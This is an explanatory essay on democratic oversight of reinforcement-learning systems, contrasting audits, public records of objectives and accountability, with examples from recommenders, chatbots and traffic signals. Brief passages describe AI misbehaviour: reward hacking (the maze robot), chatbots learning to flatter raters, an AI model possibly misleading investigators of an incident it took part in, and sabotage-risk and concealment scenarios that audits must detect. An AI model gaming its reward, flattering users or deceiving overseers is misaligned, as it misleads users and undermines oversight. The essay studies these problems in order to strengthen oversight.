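# Democratic oversight of reinforcement-learning systems: is auditing enough?

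## What a reinforcement-learning system is told to pursue, and what democratic oversight would mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training software by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and learns which actions earn the most reward over time. Companies and public bodies use it, or methods close to it, to choose which adverts people see, to shape the answers of chatbots and to set speed limits on a motorway. Someone has to decide what earns reward. When a system affects many people who want different things, that decision also determines whose interests count and by how much.

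Democratic oversight of a reinforcement-learning (RL) system would mean that the public and its representatives can learn what it pursues, approve or refuse that aim, question the people in charge and have the system changed. Lawmakers in New York City and the European Union have turned to audits, independent examinations of whether a system or company meets stated claims or standards. How much an audit can contribute to democratic oversight depends on which parts of an RL system involve contestable choices.

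### States, actions, rewards and the horizon

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains the basic terms with an imaginary video app. The app plays a video as soon as the user opens it, and another whenever the user skips or reaches the end. The *state* is the situation in which the system must act, here the record of what this user has watched and skipped. The *action* is the choice of the next video. The *reward* might be the minutes the user then spends watching, and the *reward function* is the rule that calculates that number from what happened. Training produces a *learned policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

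An engineer could write such a rule by hand, for example to show recent videos on whatever topic the user most often watches to the end. That rule would bore some people and would never show them a new topic they might like. With RL, the engineer sets only the general form of the rule and the reward, and the system works out the rest through repeated trials. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that nobody decides whether a given teenager should see a given video. The human decision was to reward minutes watched, although, as Gilbert and colleagues remark of Twitter, people presumably do not use a site to maximise their time on it.

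Training usually aims at a discounted sum of rewards. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (their name for a proposed public document recording what a system is optimised for), write it as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $t$ counts time steps from the present ($t = 0$), $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $H$ is the last step that counts. The formula multiplies each reward by the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less unless $\gamma$ is 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its full value, and one fifty steps away for about 8%. Because chance and other people's behaviour affect what happens, in practice the system is trained to raise the average value of this sum.

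A system's *horizon* is how far ahead, and over how much of the world, the consequences of its actions count towards its reward. $H$ and $\gamma$ together set how far ahead, while how much of the world depends on what the reward function measures. Designers choose both. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If its planning horizon is too short, it may learn to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign, wearing out the brakes and making other drivers react defensively. If the horizon is too long, it may learn to crawl along well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles away. The same reward function can therefore produce quite different driving, so anyone who wants to know what a system is optimised for (its *objective*) has to know the horizon as well.

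### Which real systems fit

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees, are the clearest example. Pinterest ranks adverts by a score that adds expected revenue to a weighted sum of predicted user actions, such as clicks or purchases. Traditionally, a leadership team from several departments sets such weights by hand. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, built an RL system that chooses the weights separately for each request. They set $\gamma$ to 0, so only the immediate reward counted.

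They then ran live tests of different reward functions, which show the effect of the choice unusually clearly. A reward combining revenue with predicted clicks and purchases raised the click-through rate by 9.71% over hand-tuning, with no statistically significant change in revenue. A reward of revenue alone raised revenue by 0.23%, but lowered the click-through rate by 0.74%, the rate of clicks lasting more than 30 seconds by 3.81%, and the conversion rate (purchases and similar actions) by 6.29%. The human judgement once used in hand-tuning moved into the coefficients of the reward function. For one type of campaign, a predicted click has a coefficient of 1.0, a predicted long click 0.5, and a predicted purchase zero.

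Other recommenders are trained on longer-term rewards or different measures. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes one trained to maximize discounted rewards over a user's whole session. It beat models trained on single steps when the researchers estimated long-term value from logged data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports on a short-video platform that trained its recommender partly on users' answers to questionnaires. In a seven-day live test, reported satisfaction and watch time both rose. That is good for the platform, but it doesn't show which of the two the company would choose if they conflicted.

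Chatbots can be described in the same terms. In the mapping that Gilbert and colleagues propose, the state is the text of the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the reward comes from signals such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. Many developers explicitly train chatbots this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer chooses the raters and their instructions rather than writing the reward function as a formula, and those choices help determine what is rewarded, much as the coefficients do at Pinterest.

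The best example from a public road is a speed-limit system on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, described in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent ... Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In March 2024, the team put 67 electronic speed-limit controllers there under a learned policy. Every 30 seconds, each controller picks a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour, based on the speed and density of traffic at nearby sensors and the limit proposed by the next controller downstream. The reward function has three weighted terms, which penalise high limits in congested traffic, favour a smooth slow-down before a queue, and favour high limits when the road is clear. The team trained the controllers in a simulator before installing them and added safety guards that can override them.

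The first data showed a 26% fall in the crash rate. The US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), using a year and a half of data, reports a 14% reduction in crashes. Both figures come from before-and-after comparisons, which cannot fully separate the controllers' effect from that of other changes on the road. Anyone would welcome fewer crashes, but a driver cannot judge from these figures whether the engineers' weights strike the right balance between safety and speed.

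In energy, Google already uses the predictions of trained models to adjust equipment settings and spread load in its data centres, which Gilbert and colleagues cite as an example of prediction turning into action. Their earlier white paper treats RL for power grids as a near-future prospect that could improve efficiency but could also cause cascading outages.

The hardest systems to classify are those in which the software only predicts. A model estimates which posts people will click on, and engineers deploy it, watch a metric, retrain the model on fresh data and keep the changes that raise the metric. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL", because the loop as a whole searches for whatever raises a score, with engineers doing part of what an algorithm would otherwise do. This broad definition seems better for oversight, because a law covering only software that its makers label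 as RL would miss many social media feeds, whose objective may appear on a management dashboard but never in the code as a reward function. The definition arguably stretches the term, since an engineer who sees something going wrong can stop. Gilbert and colleagues grant in their white paper that such human decisions can reduce *reward hacking*, where a system meets the literal terms of its reward function but defeats its purpose.

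### Three kinds of feedback

All of these systems act on the world and then respond to the result. They do this in three ways, which Gilbert and colleagues illustrate with a thermostat and a video site.

In *control feedback*, a fixed rule determines the action from the state. A thermostat, for example, repeatedly reads the temperature and turns the furnace on or off by the same rule.

*Behavioural feedback* changes the rule based on results. A smart thermostat that keeps overshooting can learn to adjust how quickly it starts the furnace, and a recommender can learn from watch times to offer a user more of one kind of video.

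*Exogenous feedback* occurs when a system changes the world around it and those changes alter the data it learns from. If a recommender shows attention-grabbing videos to more viewers, creators make more such videos, which changes the supply the system learns from.

A designer could in principle bring some of this wider change inside the horizon by measuring it and counting it in the reward. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that anyone could include all of it, because that would take rich enough observations and a long enough horizon. Something is always left out, and having to decide what is one reason they give for saying that reward design often "amounts to a political decision".

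Choosing a reward function becomes political when the objective divides benefits and burdens among people who could reasonably disagree about the division, as it does even for a set of traffic lights. A reward function for playing chess or for keeping one person's living room at 20 degrees, however, raises no question for the public.

### A junction with two signal plans

In research on RL for traffic signals, reward functions mostly count vehicles. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) is typical. Its controller, trained on a simulated four-way junction, receives a reward equal to minus the summed delay of all vehicles, each scaled by a maximum expected delay, and the formula does not include pedestrians. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on coordinating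 several junctions with RL and found only two whose reward functions counted anything beyond vehicles, such as pedestrians.

Suppose a junction serves 1,000 drivers and 500 pedestrians an hour, and the city can run one of two signal plans. The figures are invented, but the drivers' waits are realistic in size. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports simulated average waits per vehicle of 20.8 seconds under an RL controller and 31.3 seconds under conventional signals.

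| | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Wait per driver | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Wait per pedestrian | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| All drivers, per hour | 20,000 seconds | 30,000 seconds |
| All pedestrians, per hour | 40,000 seconds | 20,000 seconds |
| Everyone, per hour | 60,000 seconds | 50,000 seconds |

If the reward function counts car delay alone, plan P wins by 20,000 seconds to 30,000. If it counts everyone's seconds equally, plan Q wins by 50,000 to 60,000. Between these lies a whole range of possible objectives. Let $w$ be the weight on a pedestrian's second when a driver's second has a weight of 1. The total cost of plan P is then $20{,}000 + 40{,}000w$ and that of plan Q is $30{,}000 + 20{,}000w$. Plan Q costs less when

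$$30{,}000 + 20{,}000w < 20{,}000 + 40{,}000w$$

which comes down to $w > 0.5$. Anyone who thinks a pedestrian's second matters more than half as much as a driver's should want plan Q.

With the controller's logs and the traffic counts, an auditor can recompute the delays, try other signal plans in a simulator, and report whether the controller keeps the stated kind of delay as low as it can. The auditor can also publish the 80-second wait and work out that running plan P makes sense only if $w$ is no higher than 0.5, which might embarrass a city that says it puts walking first. But the auditor cannot find the correct value of $w$ in the logs or in any further traffic data, because choosing it is a judgement about how to treat people.

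Setting $w$ to 1 is an attractive rule, but it leaves too much open to be simply neutral. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the review of signal papers, set both of their weights to 1 and present this as treating every traveller equally. Their reward counts the occupants of vehicles, while others count vehicles. In the example above, putting two people in every car would double the drivers' side of the sum and make plans P and Q tie at 80,000 seconds each. Someone else might say that a pedestrian standing in the rain deserves more weight than a driver sitting in the dry, or that nobody should ever wait more than a minute, which would rule out plan P whatever the totals. Each of these objectives is defensible, and they do not all pick the same plan.

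An engineer might answer that better technology dissolves the dispute. There is something in this. In the 2025 simulation of pedestrians and vehicles together, the RL controller gave people on foot signalled crossings while keeping vehicles waiting about as long as they did at crossings without signals (20.8 seconds against 20.7). If a third plan beats both P and Q for drivers and for pedestrians alike, the city should adopt it, and nobody need argue about $w$ on that occasion. Once the waste is gone, though, giving more green time to one group takes it from the other, and the argument comes back. (The sums also hold traffic constant, whereas in practice waiting times affect who turns up at the junction.)

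### Verification, authorisation and accountability

The junction makes it possible to pull apart three things that talk of "oversight" tends to run together.

*Verification* means checking whether the system does what its owner says it does. A controller that runs plan P passes if the city says the system minimises car delay, but fails if the city says it counts everyone equally. Verification tests the system against the stated objective without evaluating the objective itself.

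*Authorisation* is a decision about what a system may pursue, made in advance by those entitled to make it. A city council could vote to set $w$ to 1, or a statute could let a transport authority choose $w$ within set bounds. An engineer who enters a value because the software needs one may choose well, but has not authorised anything. For a private platform, it is less clear who is entitled to decide. Pinterest's managers plainly have a company's ordinary authority over its own product, but it is disputed whether the public is entitled to any say in how they weigh revenue against clicks.

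*Accountability* comes afterwards, and *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government by the political scientist Mark Bovens, briefly describes it as "the obligation to explain and justify conduct", which an actor owes to a forum such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct. The forum can then ask questions and debate whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from a fine or a veto to a ruined reputation. Scholars still commonly divide accountability into these three stages, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets out.

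Bovens's definition of accountability includes the *possibility* of consequences. Without it, an organisation is only providing information. On this account, publishing the junction's reward function on a website would be transparency, which is a useful precondition for accountability. Inviting residents to a workshop about $w$ would be participation, which informs a decision before it is made. Accountability would require, for example, the head of the city's traffic department to explain the 80-second wait to a council committee that can press for answers and act if they are poor.

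This use of the word is deliberately narrower than the everyday one. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for how an organisation behaves, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement by which a forum can hold the organisation to account. A company can sincerely claim the virtue without being subject to any such arrangement.

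In Bovens's 2007 account, auditors can be a forum in their own right, but a weak one. Audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements, but they usually cannot enforce them. Enforcement is left to parliament, which can press a minister, who can then press the agency. An audit's effect therefore depends heavily on who backs the auditor. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies Bovens's three conditions to existing arrangements for governing AI. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI as strong, because it has public summaries of decisions, advisory committees that debate them, and the power to recall a product. Rost rates the use of risk-scoring software in American criminal sentencing as strained, because trade secrecy blocks information and the developer faces no structured forum in which it must justify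 errors. Rost presents these as one analyst's ratings, but the difference between the two cases owes more to the institutions around the software than to the software itself.

Bovens makes two further points that bear on RL in particular. The first is what political scientists call the problem of many hands, in which a decision passes through so many people that outsiders struggle to work out who should answer for it. An advert on Pinterest reflects the managers' priorities, the engineers' coefficients, the advertiser's bid and a learned policy that nobody wrote line by line. The second is the democratic chain of delegation. Voters delegate to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials, and each can hold the next to account. A city's signal controller is at the end of such a chain, but a company's recommender is not, and the public can influence it only through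 legislation, regulators, courts or pressure in the press.

Verification, authorisation and accountability can each be present without the others. A council may authorise equal weights and never check whether the contractor's controller applies them. An engineer may choose $w$ alone and later give a full and honest account of it to a committee with real powers, which is accountability without authorisation. Bovens concedes that reviewing past decisions and shaping future ones are hard to separate in practice, because officials who expect hard questions adjust their plans beforehand, and a parliament that dislikes an answer can amend the mandate. If scrutiny after the fact reliably changed the next choice of objective, the lack of a prior vote would be easier to accept, and the case for audits would be stronger.

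People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about which institutions to build. Some think independent audits should be the main form of oversight, because examiners with proper access and legal backing can hold a system's owner to its commitments. Others think auditors, courts and regulators first need a public record of each system's objective, the reasons for it and the alternatives its designers rejected. Supporters of public participation want ordinary people to help set the objectives themselves, for instance in assemblies chosen by lot. Still others would leave the choice to legislatures, regulators and public owners, because these bodies have the standing to set an objective and the power to change it.

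## The case for auditing as the main form of oversight

Almost nobody who writes about auditing AI claims that audits alone would be enough. The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for outside experts to examine the companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. It presents auditing as a complement to a company's own safety work and government regulation, not a replacement for either. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position on California's frontier AI law. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

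Together these proposals suggest that independent audits should be the main form of oversight for AI systems, which is a somewhat stronger position than either group states.

The argument starts from a division of labour already used for medicines, aircraft and company accounts, in which legislators set a broad goal and experts check whether companies meet it. For a chatbot, the goal might be that it must not endanger its users. Legislators cannot sensibly vote on the coefficients in its reward function, which engineers may change several times before a bill leaves committee.

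Those experts need to see material that the public cannot. A company that published everything about its safeguards would give away trade secrets and help anyone trying to break those safeguards, and most readers could not interpret the material. An auditor can study it in confidence and publish a conclusion. People who use a chatbot could rely on that audit without reading code, much as shareholders already rely on audited accounts.

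Companies are badly placed to check their own systems, because the people who judge whether a product is safe work for an employer that wants to launch it. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify their own work. They also point out that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested AI models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

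Brundage and colleagues doubt that government could hire and keep enough specialists to do all the auditing itself, and they don't want to concentrate power over AI oversight in one institution. An agency that audited chatbots directly would have privileged access to software that many people use to learn about politics, and citizens might reasonably prefer that someone else have that access. They propose private auditors supervised by government, which would set minimum rules for auditors and punish negligent ones.

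### What an auditor does

People use the word *audit* for several jobs. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company has followed a written rule, such as a statute or its own safety policy.

A behavioural audit examines what a system does. An auditor might open two accounts on a video app, both posing as 14-year-olds, have one linger on dieting videos while the other skips them, and record what the app plays to each over the next week. The company doesn't need to cooperate, though its terms of service may forbid such accounts. Brundage and colleagues want carefully limited legal protection for people who test systems in good faith. The results show how the recommender treats those two accounts, but not what it is optimised for or how it treats everyone else.

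An organisation-wide audit covers the company's models, its computing hardware and the people who decide what to release. Brundage and colleagues prefer this approach because an accurate audit of one product can still give a misleading picture of the company. The public chatbot may have strong safeguards while staff use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. Engineers may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single chat may still help with it when other software splits the task into harmless-looking pieces.

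As an example of an audit, suppose a company's published safety policy promises never to release a chatbot that encourages self-harm in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations with distressed users.

The auditor and the company first agree on the audit's *scope*, which is the set of systems and risks it will cover, and the report later lists anything they left out and why. If they cover only the public chatbot, a version tuned for schools goes unaudited. The auditor then needs *criteria* for what counts as passing. The company's promise is one criterion, and the auditor can add the law and good industry practice.

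The auditor next asks for *access*, which includes several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, records of past release decisions, and interviews with the staff who made those decisions. Sensitive material can stay on the company's premises or on secured computers. If the company refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors already can.

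The auditor then gathers *evidence*. Suppose the auditor runs 10,000 test conversations and the chatbot never encourages self-harm. That sounds convincing, but for a model that fails at exactly the permitted rate, the probability of such a clean run is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

A model right at the limit would therefore pass this test perfectly about 37% of the time. To bring that probability below 5%, the auditor needs roughly 30,000 conversations without a failure. The test conversations also have to resemble the ones that distressed people really have. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure.

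The auditor forms an *opinion* from this evidence. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records the company's objections. At *publication*, different readers usually receive different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and sometimes a regulator receive the full report, while the public receives a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. *Follow-up* means checking that the company has fixed the problems the auditor found, and testing again when the system changes.

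### How much an audit can assure

An audit can take three weeks or several years, and the public needs to know which kind it is being asked to trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their estimates of readiness date from January 2026, and those for levels above AAL-1 depend on further investment.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could conclude | What could still escape notice | Estimated readiness |
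|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Standard tests of this system found no glaring problem | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; some access to model internals, decision records, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
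| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to all models and relevant decisions | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

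The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor re-runs a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. The auditor doesn't have a good chance of catching a company that hides things until AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

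A review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. It examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. An audit at that level gives the public something much weaker than the dependable conclusion described in the argument for auditing. The public would learn only that the auditors found nothing obviously wrong with the product and took the company's word for a good deal.

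Even a sound audit conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check each part of a system as often as its rate of change requires. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine a major training run or release when it happens, and monitor the live system's behaviour automatically. A certificate would lapse when the facts behind it changed. This is sensible, but nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new examination. Krywko similarly reports, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

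### Who pays, and who audits the auditors

Auditors of company accounts are usually paid by the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues blame failures such as Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, partly on auditors who depended on a few large clients. Supporters of AI auditing reply that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, notes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) that Arthur Andersen collapsed because it had approved Enron's accounts. The risk of collapse is a real deterrent, but having a reputation to protect did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving those accounts.

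A rule that payment must not depend on the result is only a partial safeguard, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. Financial auditing often treats a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose clients pay equal fees needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, but few companies build frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues concede that the threshold may have to be higher for AI. They want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the companies they audit, and they want a waiting period for people who move between auditors and audited companies. They also call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. One way to do this would be a levy on developers, with a public body choosing the auditors.

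Some companies may also employ internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends them as a complement to outside evaluation because they can give boards and regulators a view of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

AI adds an unusual conflict of interest because investigators increasingly use AI models in their work. The technology news site TNW (2026) described an inquiry into an AI incident in which investigators relied on a model even though a version of it had taken part in the incident. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. The company under investigation had supplied the model and paid for the inquiry.

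To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after Enron to oversee financial auditors. The AI version would be a non-profit that sets standards for audits, accredits auditors, inspects their work and withdraws accreditation from bad ones. It could check an audit by giving a second team the same access and seeing whether they reach the same result. Government would have the final say on its standards, which would give the body some democratic backing. To limit capture, its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members.

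In finance, the PCAOB sets rules for how auditors work, while a separate body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, sets rules for what American companies' accounts must contain. An auditor of AI auditors would fill the PCAOB's role, but it would not settle what an AI system should pursue, and AI currently has no equivalent of the accounting board to do so.

### What the law requires in late 2026

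Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The state's House passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in January 2028. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*) and have revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, so expense is a weak objection.

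DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that each developer must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risks" from its models. Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's framework requirements, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer hires the auditor, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) notes that payment cannot depend on the findings and the auditor can have no other financial interest in the company.

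The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets or national security. The state has no explicit right to see the unredacted version, which is a serious weakness if the audit is meant to help it hold developers to account. Penalties for breaking the act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated ones. Only the state can pursue them, because the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

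California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire auditors. In September 2026, according to the trade publication CIO Dive, California's governor signed two laws that prepare for a voluntary market in AI audits. One sets up a process for writing standards for independent verifiers. The other creates a register of AI auditors and, according to the Transparency Coalition, bars anyone unregistered from offering AI audits. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, objects that laws like these become outdated almost immediately. California has at least left the technical standards to working groups, which can revise them more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for auditors.

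Other proposals would go further. A December bill in California would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies (Washenko, 2026). In Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. OpenAI supports another federal measure, the FRONTIER Act, which would also require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. None of these had become law by early December 2026.

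The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. For general-purpose AI models, the EU relies more on public experts. TNW reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts began work in June 2026 and can send formal alerts under the AI Act.

### Whose standard does the auditor apply?

The argument for auditing depends on already having a legitimate standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI mostly lacks one. They find no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria, and "few substantive standards" in existing regulations, which generally require companies to have some safety policy but let them decide much of its content. CDT likewise sees little agreement about which risks matter most.

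In Illinois, then, the legislature requires a developer to have a framework, the developer writes much of it, and the auditor checks that the developer follows it. In the example of the invented chatbot company, 30,000 clean conversations give an auditor good evidence that the company kept its promise. But the company chose the figure of 1 in 10,000 itself, and it could have passed more easily by choosing 1 in 1,000.

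As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. That should produce better tests, but it also moves a decision about acceptable harm from an engineer at the AI company to an expert at the auditing firm, neither of whom the public chose.

A supporter of audits can answer that some goals need very little authorisation. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help people make nerve gas, so the hard question is whether the safeguards work, and auditors are the right people to answer it. For other harms, the missing standards could still be written. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. This seems right for harms that almost everyone wants to avoid, and auditing could reasonably be the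 main form of oversight for them. It helps much less with the junction, where a standard that protected drivers and pedestrians from disaster would still not settle the weight $w$.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine misuse, unintended behaviour, poor security and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on chatbots, addiction and the encouragement of self-harm. Including this last category might bring the choice of objective within an auditor's reach, because an objective can lead directly to these harms. If users give a thumbs up to flattering answers and the company trains its chatbot on those ratings, the chatbot may learn to flatter people who would be better off talking to a friend or a doctor. An auditor investigating dependence would have good reason to examine the reward model and could recommend changing it.

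So the audits do cover objectives, but only as possible causes of serious harm. The auditor can say that a reward model makes dependence more likely, but again needs someone else's standard to judge how much dependence to accept in return for how much comfort. Brundage and colleagues also do not design their audits for what they call structural risks, such as people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI. Their focus on general-purpose systems also leaves out Pinterest's adverts and Tennessee's speed limits.

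The law is even narrower. According to their own comparison, the California and New York frontier laws do not cover emergent social phenomena. The Illinois audit concerns a framework for catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that made many of its users lonelier.

### Auditing the controls instead of the conduct

In the 1990s, auditing was spreading in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and environmental policy. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, traced this growth to political demands for accountability and argued that people expected more from audits than auditors could deliver.

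An auditor cannot watch every doctor treat every patient. It is far easier to check whether the hospital has a procedure for supervising doctors, whether a manager signed the form, and whether someone reviewed the complaints. Auditing therefore tends to check an organisation's controls more than its conduct. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want, which takes time away from its real work and may not improve that work.

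The Illinois act comes close to this description. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. DLA Piper points out that the act does not otherwise define "internal controls". A company could have a well-run safety committee and still sell a chatbot that encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves.

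Auditors can reasonably reply that they learn about the current model by testing its conduct, but learn something about models the company has not built yet by examining its controls. If nobody at the company has the authority to stop a release, a clean test result this year gives little assurance about next year. Auditors can also use both methods. Brundage and colleagues share Power's worry about box-ticking, and they propose combining reviews of governance with direct attempts to make the system misbehave.

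Power's later work allows for this reply. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) first set out a model of how organisations create audit trails, the records that let an outsider check their work. One of its conclusions was that auditing does not have to undermine an organisation's values and may even strengthen them. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) uses the model to answer critics who complained that the earlier book did not explain how the effects of auditing persist.

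The Illinois audits will be a good test of this, because the act allows either kind. If the first reports describe committees and procedures at length but contain little about how the models behaved in testing, Power's original criticism will fully apply to them.

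## The case for public records of objectives, tested in law

An audit needs a standard, and in the chatbot example that standard was a promise the company had written itself. Gilbert and colleagues want scrutiny to start earlier, while designers are still deciding what a system can observe, what it may do and what it is rewarded for. These decisions make up the system's *specification*, and in their 2022 white paper they argue that the main risks of RL arise there.

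The danger of a model that only predicts lies mostly in its outputs. If a bank's model underrates applicants from one district, an examiner can detect this by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later repaid. An RL system learns whatever behaviour its specification rewards, so a recommender that keeps a teenager watching until 3 a.m. may be working as specified, in which case an examiner checking for errors would find none.

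Because of exogenous feedback, creators may have changed what they make by the time anyone measures a recommender's effects, and switching the recommender off will not undo that change. Gilbert and colleagues therefore want designers to explain their choices before launch, rather than rely only on evaluating the system's behaviour afterwards.

"Too late" is an overstatement for some systems. Engineers in Tennessee can use crash data to adjust the weights in their speed-limit controller, and traffic will recover after a bad month. The argument is stronger as a point about evidence. Outsiders can spot a bad result in a system's outputs, but they can't tell from those outputs which other reward functions the designers considered or why they rejected them. Unless somebody requires the designers to record this, outsiders will probably never find out.

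### Four design choices and what can go wrong

The white paper links each of four design choices to a risk of its own.

*Scoping the horizon* risks an inappropriate flow of information, an idea from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that information should flow in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. Gilbert and colleagues point to research on recommenders that lengthened the horizon to include creators' satisfaction as well as viewers'. Such a system has to link what keeps viewers watching to what keeps creators posting. When a viewer skips a cooking video just because they are bored, the skip now affects how the platform treats the cook.

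*Defining rewards* risks reward hacking. Suppose a designer wants a robot to find its way through a maze and sets the reward at each step to

$$r = -\lVert x_t - x_d \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's position and $x_d$ is the goal. The reward rises as the robot gets closer, but nothing in the formula requires it to go through the maze, so it may learn to walk around the outside. Designers can look for such loopholes with ablation studies, in which they remove one part of the reward at a time and see how the behaviour changes. Gilbert and colleagues warn that this may still leave several workable reward functions, each with a different view of what the job is.

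*Pruning information* means limiting what the system observes so that it learns faster. A self-driving car at a four-way stop might track only its distance from other vehicles and ignore pedestrians' eyes, drivers' hand signals and horns. That is tolerable for one car, but if a single company's fleet fills the city, people have to behave in ways its sensors can register. Andrew Ng, then on the board of a self-driving company, proposed that the industry work with government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate".

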